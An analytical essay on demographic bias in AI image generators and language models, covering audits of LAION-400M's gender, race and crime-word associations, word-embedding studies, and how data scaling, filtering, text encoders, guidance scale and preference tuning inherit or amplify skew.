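Some categories clearly have a true distribution. Nurses can be counted because they hold licences. Men have made up more than 90% of recorded US serial killers in every decade since the 1950s, which is good evidence against depicting half of all serial killers as women. But the distribution still depends on the place, the period and the definition. The phrase "a serial killer" doesn't specify a period, and 61% of US serial killers were white in the 1970s, compared with 31% in the 2010s.

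No register records who is friendly. Fagan and colleagues did not compare their helpfulness scores with real behaviour, and explain that this would take many participants and an agreed definition, which researchers do not yet have. A study could count who stops to help a stranger who has dropped some papers, but the result might not hold for lending money or visiting a sick neighbour. Surveys about warmth cannot fill the gap, because they record people's beliefs about groups rather than how those groups behave. Researchers can therefore measure whether a word like "friendly" changes a model's output compared with "a person", but they cannot tell which output would be accurate.

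A census can give the distribution of ethnicity, gender and age, but it doesn't define a typical person. Someone who combines the most common traits can be unusual. Aamodt tested the standard profile of an American serial killer, a white man in his mid-to-late twenties. Of the killers, 90.8% were male, 52.5% were white and 26.7% were that age, but only 12.2% fit the whole profile.

The training data contain text and pictures from millions of people, so individual mistakes and prejudices might partly cancel out if they point in different directions. But if many writers prefer to write about the same famous killers, adding more text will make the skew more precise but won't reduce it.

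Because some killers are more famous than others, a group's share of the web pages about killers can also differ from its share of the killers. If 40 white killers had 100 web pages each and 60 Black killers had ten each, white people would make up 40% of the killers but 87% of the pages (4,000 of 4,600). A model that copied such data perfectly would draw far too many white killers, so better copying would make it less accurate about the world. These numbers are invented, and coverage studies alone cannot establish the real ratio for web data.

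In theory, a language model should copy the frequencies in its training text, because its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match them. If "he" follows a phrase nine times out of ten, the best prediction is 90%. But the output of finished products often doesn't match any plausible reality. GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone", although both phrases cover the same population. In DALL-E 3's images, 39% of nurses and 53% of construction workers were men, compared with about 12% and 94% in the US figures that Cordero and colleagues use.

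A match with real-world figures does not prove that the model copied reality. Men made up 93.9% of the criminals DALL-E 3 drew, close to their 93.3% share of federal prisoners. But it also drew every "corrupt" person as a man, so it may have a general tendency to draw bad people as men, which happens to match the prison figures. Checking many categories would help separate the two explanations, because a general tendency should produce too many men wherever their real share is low.

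Whether reproducing reality is acceptable is a question about values, and the best argument in favour is that accuracy is useful. A documentary about American serial killers in the 1970s would mislead its viewers if half the killers in its illustrations were women. Inaccurate pictures can also hide inequality. If every generated picture of a boardroom showed equal numbers of men and women, people might assume that real boardrooms do too.

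Cordero and colleagues argue that critics can still fault a model that matches the figures for reinforcing established roles and stereotypes. This objection is strongest when the user did not ask what the world looks like now. Someone who wants pictures of nurses for a careers leaflet is trying to show who could do the job, and a set in which 88% are women may discourage some of the men the leaflet is meant to recruit. The historical record is the better baseline for the documentary, but equal shares of men and women may be better for the leaflet.

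Accuracy about groups is an especially weak defence when people use software to judge individuals. Even if a model learned the exact share of serial killers who are men, that figure would give almost no reason to suspect any particular man.

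## Who appears in the training data and beside which words

People who defend a model by saying it only reflects reality assume that its training data record reality accurately. Records of people can be inaccurate in three separate ways, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or even make the results worse.

A group may make up a smaller share of the training data than of the population. Suppose half of a town's residents belong to group A and half to group B, but only 200 of the 1,000 portraits in the town archive show people from group B. A model trained on the archive will usually picture a resident as someone from group A.

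Groups may also appear beside different words. If the captions of 10% of the Bs and 2% of the As include the word "arrested", the archive contains 20 arrested Bs and 16 arrested As. If the town added 600 portraits of Bs with similar captions, the groups would be equal in size, but the archive would contain 80 arrested Bs and still only 16 arrested As. A generator that copied the archive would then draw an even larger share of its arrested people as Bs.

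The remaining problem is markedness, meaning that captions may mention a group only when the writer finds it unusual. If the archive labels every male mayor "the mayor" and every female mayor "the woman mayor", a model will learn the plain title only from pictures of men, even if the town had equal numbers of each.

### How to label 200 million people

OpenAI has not disclosed the images that DALL-E 3 learned from, so researchers study public datasets instead. The most detailed evidence is about LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images used to train several open versions of CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the perceived gender and race of nearly everyone visible in its images.

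*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) explains that the makers of LAION-400M used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its image and dropped every pair below 0.3. The dataset is therefore not a random sample of the web. If CLIP already linked "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men, this filter may have kept more pictures of them captioned with that word and discarded more pictures of other people with the same caption. The dataset could then contain some of CLIP's bias as well as the web's.

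The set is a list of web addresses, and some of the pictures had disappeared by September 2022, when Girrbach and colleagues collected their copy. They recovered 375.7 million pairs, about 91% of the original. Software then drew a box around each person it detected. In a manual check of 200 images, 82.5% were fully correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because gender labels become unreliable in such small pictures. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

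There were too many people to label by hand, so the team trained classifiers to do it. For gender, three models that can answer questions about pictures first labelled 3 million of the boxes. The team then trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes on which the models mostly agreed, and it gave the agreed label for 97% of the boxes held back for testing.

To label race, the team searched the captions for country names and words such as "Latina", then took a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group the caption suggested, which left 33.5% of the boxes in the Black sample but only 2.7% in the Latino sample. The resulting classifier was right about 87% of the time on test images chosen in the same way.

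This procedure favours people whose appearance the models associate with their group. The Latino examples would rarely include an Argentine whom most viewers would take for white, and the classifier probably labels many such people as white.

To check the labels, two people independently labelled 648 of the images. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often they agreed than chance would produce:

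κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race, the two people who labelled the images had a kappa of only 0.65. If the eight possible labels (seven groups and "unclear") were equally common, they would agree on 12.5% of the images by chance, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean they agreed on about 69%. They often disagreed about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

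The classifier agreed with the people almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.64). A better classifier would not help much, because viewers themselves disagree about ethnicity. Gender was much clearer. The classifier never labelled someone a man whom the people had labelled a woman, or the reverse.

### Who appears in LAION-400M

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The rest have no clear gender or contain both men and women. Of the boxes with one clear gender, about 55% show men.

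Girrbach and colleagues write that this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. The imbalance is probably only part of the explanation, because 55:45 is a mild skew. A generator that copied it would draw about 45 women in every 100 people. GPT Image 1.5 drew less than one woman in every 100 people for "a human being", although its training data may be quite different.

The racial skew is much larger. About 28% of the boxes show white people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked more than half of the boxes as unclear, so white people make up at least 56% of the people it labeled by race. That is near their share of the US population and almost four times their share of the world's population, which is roughly 15%.

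The true share may be even higher, because in tests the classifier wrongly labelled white people "unclear" more often than it did people from other groups. But there are also signs that it may mislabel Black people this way, so it is hard to know the direction of the error.

LAION-400M does not seem unusual. When the team ran the same classifiers on CC12M, another collection of captioned web images, they found a similar mixture with an even higher share of white people.

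The captions often name English-speaking and industrialised countries, but they name countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia less often than their populations would suggest. China is the most frequently named country, but fewer than a quarter of the pictures whose captions name it contain a person, compared with 36% for the United States. A model might therefore learn much less about Chinese people than about Chinese products and buildings.

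India is an exception. Its name appears with about 602,000 pictures of people, nearly as many as the 603,000 for the United States, even though the dataset contains far fewer South Asian people than white people. One likely reason is that Americans writing for other Americans seldom mention their own country, which would be an example of markedness.

A more direct test would use pictures that show only one person and count how often the caption states that person's race. The audit's labels make this possible.

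### Crime words

To find out who appears beside words about crime, Girrbach and colleagues retrieved every image whose caption contained at least one of 63 words, such as "thug", "terrorist", "murderer" and "fraud". They then compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset:

relative change = (share beside crime words / share overall) − 1

A change of +100% means that the group's share doubles beside crime words, and −50% means that it halves.

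| Group | Relative change beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If men's normal share is about 55%, a 57% increase raises it to about 86%. In FBI data, 88% of murderers are men, so the captions may not exaggerate the male share of serious offenders by much. They would exaggerate it more for crimes such as fraud and shoplifting, where women make up a larger share of offenders.

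A picture of a Black person is about twice as likely as a picture of a white person to have a crime word in its caption, and a picture of a Middle Eastern person is about four times as likely. These figures come from dividing each group's ratio by the ratio for white people (1.51 / 0.78 and 3.06 / 0.78).

A person beside a crime word could be a police officer making an arrest, a lawyer, an actor or the victim of a bombing, rather than someone accused of a crime. Some of the words, such as "battery" and "warrant", also have innocent meanings, and a soldier with an "assault rifle" would count because of "assault". Random mistakes of this kind should make the groups look more alike, but news photographs of soldiers could inflate the figure for Middle Eastern people in particular.

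The labels may inflate it as well. The classifier learned "Middle Eastern" partly from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many of those pictures probably came from war reporting. It could therefore be more likely to give that label to a dark-haired man in military clothing than to the same man in a suit. The audit found that its gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when little of the person was visible, so it is reasonable to suspect that the race classifier does too.

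One result suggests that part of the skew is in the pictures themselves. Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model write a new description of every person, without telling it to mention crime. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of the descriptions contained a crime word, but this was twice as common for Middle Eastern people as for white people, and nearly three times as common for men as for women. Either the web shows more Middle Eastern people in scenes of violence, or the model that wrote the descriptions is biased. The researchers acknowledge that they can't easily tell which.

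The team also measured the gender association of each crime word separately. Of the 59 that appeared often enough to measure, all but "felony" leaned towards men. But so did most of the 42 personality traits they tested. The link between men and crime words may therefore come partly from a broader habit of writing about men and partly from an association specific to crime.

The word list does not include "serial killer", so the audit cannot show whether white men appear beside that phrase more often than beside "thug".

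### The largest group and the strongest link

White people can be the largest group beside crime words even though those words are linked more strongly with other groups. The example below uses 1,000 people from the dataset who have race labels. Its shares of white and Black people follow from the audit if exactly half of all boxes are unclear. The figure of 30 Middle Eastern people is an assumption, because the audit gives their share only as "a small fraction".

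| Group | Per 1,000 people overall | Per 1,000 people beside crime words | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 560 | 437 | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| Black | 140 | 211 | 1.51 | +0.41 |
| Middle Eastern | 30 | 92 | 3.06 | +1.12 |
| Everyone else | 270 | 260 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

Middle Eastern people's share triples, but there are still almost five white people for every Middle Eastern person beside these words.

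An image generator that copied these proportions would draw white people in 44% of its crime pictures and Middle Eastern people in 9%. Someone who counted the pictures would conclude that the model associates crime with white people. But CLIP's ideal score is the logarithm in the last column, so a similarity test on the same data would rank Middle Eastern people first and white people last. Also counting pictures generated from the prompt "a person" would reconcile the two results, because it would show white people's share falling from 56% to 44% when the prompt mentioned crime.

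This may be one reason OpenCLIP's strongest crime link is between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces, while most of DALL-E 3's criminals are white. It cannot explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 98% of its thugs as Black. A generator that reproduced the average skew for all 63 words would draw Black people in about 21% of crime pictures. To reach 98%, either "thug" would need a ratio of 7 or the model would have to amplify the skew it learned. The average could easily hide one word with such a strong racial skew, because it also covers words like "phishing" and "perjury".

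### Kind words and ordinary topics

Captions also differ in tone. Girrbach and colleagues scored them with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to +1 by adding up its positive and negative words, and left out captions that scored exactly zero. Of the rest, 33% of captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions (40%) and the lowest average score (0.03). White and Southeast Asian people had the highest average scores, at about 0.11.

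The gender difference also appeared when the team used trained sentiment classifiers instead of VADER, and it fits the finding that models associate women with warmth. However, a hate-speech detector also gave higher scores to captions of women than to captions of men, and many of the highest scores were for sexual content. Part of that gap comes from the detector, which its makers trained to find hatred of women and immigrants. Even so, captions of women can contain both more praise and more abuse than captions of men, so a friendlier average does not mean that the web treats women well.

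The audit also compared the topics that appear with each group. The team turned the 200 million machine-written descriptions into lists of numbers and trained networks called sparse autoencoders to break them down into recurring themes. They matched the themes to 2,392 topics and calculated how much more often than chance each topic occurred with each group.

The most distinctive topics for Black men included basketball, American football and assault. Those for Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military, and those for East Asian men included comics and martial arts. The topics for white men were more ordinary, such as men's health, ageing, ice hockey and management, and those for white women included pregnancy, flowers and weddings. Girrbach and colleagues take this as confirmation that white people are the default in the dataset.

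The evidence for that is suggestive but weaker than it looks. The topics come from descriptions that a model wrote, so they reflect what is in the pictures and how that model describes it, not how people on the web write captions. The larger a group is, the less distinctive its topics can be. If white men make up about 28% of the people with labels, a topic can be at most 3.6 times as common among them as among everyone, which happens when every person linked with the topic is a white man. For a group that makes up 2% of the people, the limit is 50 times.

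Some of the matches are also strange. Curling and volcanic eruptions are among the most distinctive topics for Black women, and the programming language Java was matched with Southeast Asian people, apparently because an Indonesian island has the same name.

Still, the difference matters for prompts such as "a person getting older" or "a patient at a clinic". If most pictures of everyday health and ageing show white people, a model could draw white people for these prompts even if the whole dataset contained equal numbers of each group.

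### "People" and men in web text

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found that women can be mentioned as often as men in text and still appear beside different words. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words close together if writers use them in similar contexts. For example, "scientist" has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with "researcher" and 0.20 with "smart". An algorithm learned these embeddings from a May 2017 copy of much of the web, containing over 630 billion words.

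The team compared 30 words for people, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to those for women, by 0.017 on average. That is nearly half a standard deviation (0.465), which psychologists would call a medium effect. The link of men with science and women with the arts is more than twice as strong by the same measure.

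Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in this text, so the difference cannot come from women being mentioned less. The difference remained when Bailey and colleagues removed words such as "he", which writers have traditionally used for a person of unknown gender. They also found it with a different algorithm and in a collection of medical research and clinical notes.

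The team also found that 538 words for personality traits were closer on average to words for men, though the effect was smaller (0.286). The result was similar (0.264) for 252 verbs describing what people do or have done to them.

Words for women were closer to traits that people consider typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to traits they consider typical of men, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both. This resembles markedness, in which men are treated as the general case and women as a special case with particular traits. A language model that learned only this pattern might portray men in a wide range of roles and women in a narrower range.

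A language model trained on such text will not necessarily write mostly about men, because the average difference in similarity is small and a prompt contains far more context than a single word. GPT-3.5, for example, invented mostly women in the personality experiment.

The study does not measure ethnicity. Bailey and colleagues suggest extending it by using first names, which can indicate both gender and race.

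### Jobs and ages in online pictures

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues expected pictures to be more skewed by gender than text, because a picture usually shows a person's gender, while a sentence can leave it out. In August 2020, they searched Google Images for 3,495 categories of people, such as "nurse" and "neighbour", and collected the first 100 pictures for each. Thousands of online workers labelled the gender of the faces. For the text, the team measured how closely 2,986 of these categories were associated with men or women in Google News.

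In the pictures, 62% of the categories leaned towards men, compared with 56% in the news text. On a scale from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men), the average score was 0.14 for pictures and 0.03 for text. The picture score means that men made up about 57% of the faces on average. The text score does not convert to a percentage, because it comes from word embeddings that the team rescaled to fit the same range. The claim that the male bias is over four times as strong in pictures is therefore less precise than it sounds, although the difference remained when the team tried other ways of rescaling.

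The team compared the pictures with US employment figures for 685 occupations. The average occupation was about 54% male in the official figures and 57.5% male in the pictures, so the pictures slightly exaggerated the share of men. The news text showed no overall lean towards either gender.

Captions can also make an occupation look more gender-balanced than it is. Hamidieh and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions that contained both a job title and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69% of 18,742 captions with "nurse" and male in 74% of 11,939 captions with "CEO". The other 31% of the "nurse" captions had a male pronoun, although only about 12% of US nurses are men. However, the pronoun may refer to someone else, as in "a nurse takes his temperature", so these percentages may not match the genders of the nurses described.

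Online pictures distort age more clearly than they distort the overall number of men. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) covers about 1.4 million images and videos, and women appeared younger than men in every collection. Among celebrities whose real ages were available, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men in pictures from the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

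Make-up and flattering photographs cannot explain that gap, because the celebrity ages are real. It may instead reflect whom the film industry hires and whom the public wants to see, in which case the pictures accurately show an industry that favours young women. The results for ordinary jobs are better evidence of distortion. US census figures show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but women looked younger in Google's pictures. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the team examined, yet they looked younger than men in the pictures.

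Image generators may have learned this pattern, since the average ages in GPT Image 1.5's pictures hint at a gap similar to the one on IMDb. Language models show it too. When Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average (Nature Asia, 2025).

These studies describe the pictures people see when they search the web, which differ somewhat from those a model learns from. Google ranks the pictures it shows, while a training set also includes pictures that hardly anyone views.

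### Whether more data helps

A larger training set should contain more pictures of every group, which might reduce these problems. Birhane and colleagues tested this with open versions of CLIP that had the same design but were trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion pairs. The models chose one of eight labels for photographs of 597 people: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The people had stated their own race and gender. They all wore the same grey T-shirt and kept a neutral expression, so clothing and smiles could not explain the results.

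The table shows the percentage of men each model labelled "criminal". The first number is for the model trained on the smaller dataset, and the second is for the model trained on the larger one.

| Group | ViT-B-32 (smaller model) | ViT-B-16 (smaller model) | ViT-L-14 (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
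| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |

Training on more data made the larger model use "criminal" much more often and both smaller models use it less. But the reduction was uneven across groups. In ViT-B-32, the gap between Black and white men grew from about 10 percentage points to 46, partly because the model had labelled nearly everyone a criminal when trained on less data.

The increase in the larger model is also less dramatic than it looks, because for Black men the extra data mostly replaced one insulting label with another. "Criminal" rose by about as much as "suspicious person" fell, and "human being" hardly changed. The change was worse for White women, whose share of "human being" labels fell by 56 points, while "suspicious person" rose by 34 and "criminal" by 21.

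Birhane and colleagues warn that changing the labels or the wording could reverse such results, and that the models also differed in batch size and length of training. The experiment shows that more data does not reliably remove the problem, but it is weak evidence that more data causes it. An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reported that the average "criminal" score for Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65 with the larger dataset. Three of its four authors also worked on the later study, and both studies used the same faces, so it is not independent confirmation.

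The Mozilla Foundation reports that hateful content and negative stereotypes were nearly 12% more frequent in LAION-2B's captions than in those of the smaller LAION-400M. LAION-2B's makers had lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28, which let in captions that matched their pictures less closely. This could have let in more abuse, but it would also have let in many harmless captions that are just vague.

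More data of the same quality would not necessarily make a model less biased. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that the more data a CLIP model had learned from, the more the structure of its first impressions of faces resembled people's. If people share a prejudice about which faces look trustworthy, more captions will give a model more examples of it.

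## How much of the bias models inherit and how much they add

A model inherits a skew when its output repeats the proportions in its training data, and it amplifies the skew when its output is more lopsided than the data. For a group that the data over-represent, the simplest measure is:

amplification = group's share of the output − group's share of the data

If men make up 75% of the engineers in the training images and 90% of the engineers a model draws, the amplification is 15 percentage points. An amplification of zero would mean the model copied the skew exactly.

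Men make up about 55% of the people in LAION-400M who have a clear gender label. In Balestri's audit, 99.2% of the people GPT Image 1.5 drew for "a human being" were men. If the model had learned from data with the same mixture as LAION-400M, it would have raised the share of men by about 44 percentage points. But OpenAI has not published its training data, so this comparison only illustrates how a model could amplify bias. Few training captions may contain the phrase "a human being", and the pictures with those captions could show a much higher share of men than the whole collection.

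### Predicting a model's skew from its data

The strongest evidence that models inherit bias comes from the second half of *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, where Girrbach and colleagues compared the dataset with models trained on it or on similar data. They started with 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times.

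They then measured how strongly the models linked the same words with each gender. For CLIP, they compared how well each word fitted pictures of women with how well it fitted pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they generated 100 pictures per word with each version, 742,000 in all, and counted the women.

If we plot each word as a point, with its skew in the data on one axis and its skew in the model on the other, we can draw the straight line that fits the points best. R-squared measures how well that line predicts the model's skew:

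R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line / squared errors of always guessing the average)

R² is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. R² was 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures of women and men the team used, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03.

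So the data predict 60% to 70% of the variation between words. This is easily misread as "60% to 70% of the bias comes from the data". A model can be perfectly predictable and still exaggerate every skew, as in this invented example:

| Women's share in the data | Model that copies | Model that amplifies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% |
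| 70% | 70% | 90% |

R² is 1 for both models, but the slope of the line is 1 for the model that copies and 2 for the one that amplifies. R² would also be 1 if a model drew 20 percentage points fewer women than the data for every word.

The unexplained 30% to 40% may have causes other than amplification. The Stable Diffusion models learned from parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection than the one studied, so differences between the two datasets may explain some of the mismatch. Words can also become associated with a gender indirectly. "Lieutenant" might rarely appear with a clear picture of a person but often appear near "army", which mostly accompanies pictures of men. Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct co-occurrences, so they would miss such associations.

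The fit was weaker for the words from the So-B-IT audit than for the longer list of social roles, probably because So-B-IT includes more adjectives and other general words, which often describe something other than a person. A caption containing "friendly" may be about a dog or a hotel, so the word's link with gender is probably harder to predict than that of "sailor".

The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures of non-white people appeared beside each word. If a word has 100 pictures and 3% of the people in them are Middle Eastern, the estimate depends on three pictures. The lack of a clear result for race is a serious gap because the white default is much more consistent across models than the male default.

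### Captions that differ from prompts

Models learn to match the frequencies in their data, so it is puzzling that they would amplify its biases. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argue in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that most of the apparent amplification comes from flawed comparisons. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each occupation, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic", and compared them with 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation.

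Their formula measures how far each set is from an even split:

amplification = |% women in output − 50| − |% women in data − 50|

The average was 12.57 points. The formula doesn't account for the direction of the skew, so a model that turned a 70% male occupation into a 90% female one would score +20. The team therefore excluded occupations whose skew changed direction.

However, the prompts did not state the person's gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. Captions mentioned gender more often when it was unusual for the job, stating it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The pictures captioned with just "mechanic", as in a neutral prompt, therefore had a higher share of men than the full set of mechanic pictures.

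Some words also change meaning. Training captions with "president" include the heads of clubs and companies, but the prompt mostly produced national leaders.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were closer to the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | The four prompts | 12.57 |
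| Those that state no gender | The four prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | The four prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar and no gender stated | The four prompts | 4.35 |
| All that mention the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Those that state no gender | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the model mostly copied the bias in its training data. The 2.05 is a fairer test than the 0.68, which slightly understates how much bias the model added. Many of the captions behind the 0.68 state a gender, and the model followed that instruction 98% of the time.

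The 4.35 figure also covers a wide range. Amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", so something besides stated gender must matter for the second wording. Stable Diffusion uses OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts, and CLIP's training data are private, so Seshadri and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining skew came from CLIP.

The skew is still harmful under their explanation, because people type short prompts rather than captions. Someone who asks for "a mechanic" will see fewer women than the training pictures of mechanics contain. But the explanation changes the remedy, because rewriting the captions might help more than adding pictures of women whose captions all say "female mechanic".

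The experiment covered only gender, but the same thing could happen with race. Suppose 560 of 1,000 people in a dataset are white, and captions mention race for 5% of the white people and 80% of the others (both rates are invented). The captions that don't mention race would then describe 532 white people and 88 others. When a prompt doesn't mention race, a model that reproduced those proportions without adding any bias would draw white people 86% of the time, although they make up only 56% of the 1,000.

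### Filters

Developers remove some images before training, which can change the balance between groups. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. To test the filters, it trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, while the other produced almost only men.

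OpenAI suggests two reasons why its filters for sexual images would remove more images of women than of men. The original data may show women in sexual contexts more often, and the detection software may itself have been biased. The captions support the idea that more images of women were removed, since filtering cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

These cuts seem too small to explain the pictures of CEOs by themselves. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, 86 mentions of "woman" would remain for every 94 of "man", so "woman" would fall from 50% to about 48% of the mentions. The filters may have removed business pictures of women at a much higher rate, or the model may have exaggerated a small change.

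OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real images, a classifier estimates the probability that an image came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one, and the weight is the first probability divided by the second. An image with an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

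For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and targeted narrower categories instead. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this reduced the bias against drawing women. In an early trial, the people in the model's pictures were mostly white, young and female. Users chose their own prompts, so some may have asked for young women, but the system card also describes this mix as the model's default.

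Whether a filter counts as amplifying bias depends on the baseline. The filtered GLIDE model was more skewed than the web, but it may have reproduced the skew in its own training images fairly accurately.

### The text encoder

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP as its text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers, so any gender skew in CLIP can carry over into the pictures.

*LightFair* (2025) measured gender skew in the encoded prompts for various occupations and again after the image network had processed them. The encoder introduced a skew and the image network increased it. Correcting the encoder made the pictures less skewed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the encoder contributes to their skew.

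For video, *FAIRT2V* (2026) goes further and calls the encoded prompt the primary source of demographic bias. It reports that CLIP clusters occupations by gender even when the prompts are neutral. But both teams were developing corrections for this part of the system, so they had less reason to examine the other parts closely. It is also hard to establish that the encoded prompt is the primary source when the image network learned from similarly skewed pictures.

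### Guidance

Most diffusion models use a technique called guidance to make pictures match the prompt better. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one. The software then moves the picture further in the direction that separates the two predictions:

guided prediction = empty prediction + w × (prompted prediction − empty prediction)

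The guidance scale, w, sets how far. At w = 1 the result is just the prompted prediction. Higher values aim at pictures that fit the prompt unusually well, in effect raising the fit to the power w:

P(picture | prompt, w) ∝ P(picture) × P(prompt | picture)^w

Suppose a model draws equal numbers of men and women for an empty prompt, and every picture of a man fits "engineer" three times as well as every picture of a woman. At a guidance weight of w = 1, 75% of the engineers it draws are men. At w = 2 the share is 90%, and at w = 4 it is almost 99%. Users could therefore almost never see a female engineer even if the training data contained plenty of them.

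Guidance applies the power to the fit, not to the size of the group. If 80% of the people a model drew for an empty prompt were white and "a person" fitted everyone equally well, guidance would leave the share at 80%. It would raise the share only if "a person" fitted white faces better, which could happen if captions name ethnicity more often for people who aren't white.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) tested guidance in *How I Met Your Bias*, using models they had trained on small datasets with a known skew. In one set of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With weak guidance, a model could produce pictures less skewed than its data, while with strong guidance the same model amplified the skew. So there is no single answer to how much bias such a model has learned.

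The number of steps a model takes to remove noise can also affect how stereotyped its pictures are. When Roos and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw "a portrait photo of a lawyer", taking more steps raised the share of pictures that matched the male stereotype from 94.9% to 98.7%.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured guidance in newer generators. They split the total bias into two parts:

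total bias = (share at the chosen scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

Some of the skew comes from guidance and the rest from the model itself. Researchers generated pictures for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales, and correcting the guidance cut this to 8.4 points. The correction also reduced each occupation's largest departure from an even split of men and women, from an average of 44.3 points to 36.0. Most of the skew therefore remained, although a complete correction would have removed more.

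Guidance also exaggerated male majorities more often than female ones. The team tested 25 of the occupations with four prompt wordings each. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96% of cases where most real workers are men, but in 40% of cases where most are women. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were closer, at 75% and 71%.

Kim and colleagues trace this to the empty prompt. Both models draw more women than men when the prompt is empty, and guidance pushes the picture away from what the empty prompt would produce. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the difference shrank. A model can therefore draw too many men partly because its unprompted pictures contain too many women, which a count of the training data would not show.

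The correction had a smaller effect on racial bias. In Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced the average from 48.3 to 45.1 points, so guidance probably explains only a small part of that model's racial bias.

### Preference for the typical

Post-training often includes tuning on human preferences. People compare outputs, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then tunes the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. This can make outputs less varied if people prefer what is familiar.

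According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to favour answers that an untuned language model considers more likely, even when the answers are equally correct. Even a reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would therefore reward conventional text.

If the reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's probability, the standard tuning method in effect raises every probability to a power above 1. For example, if an untuned model continues a sentence with "he" 90% of the time and "she" 10%, squaring these probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.01, which raises the share of "he" to 98.8%.

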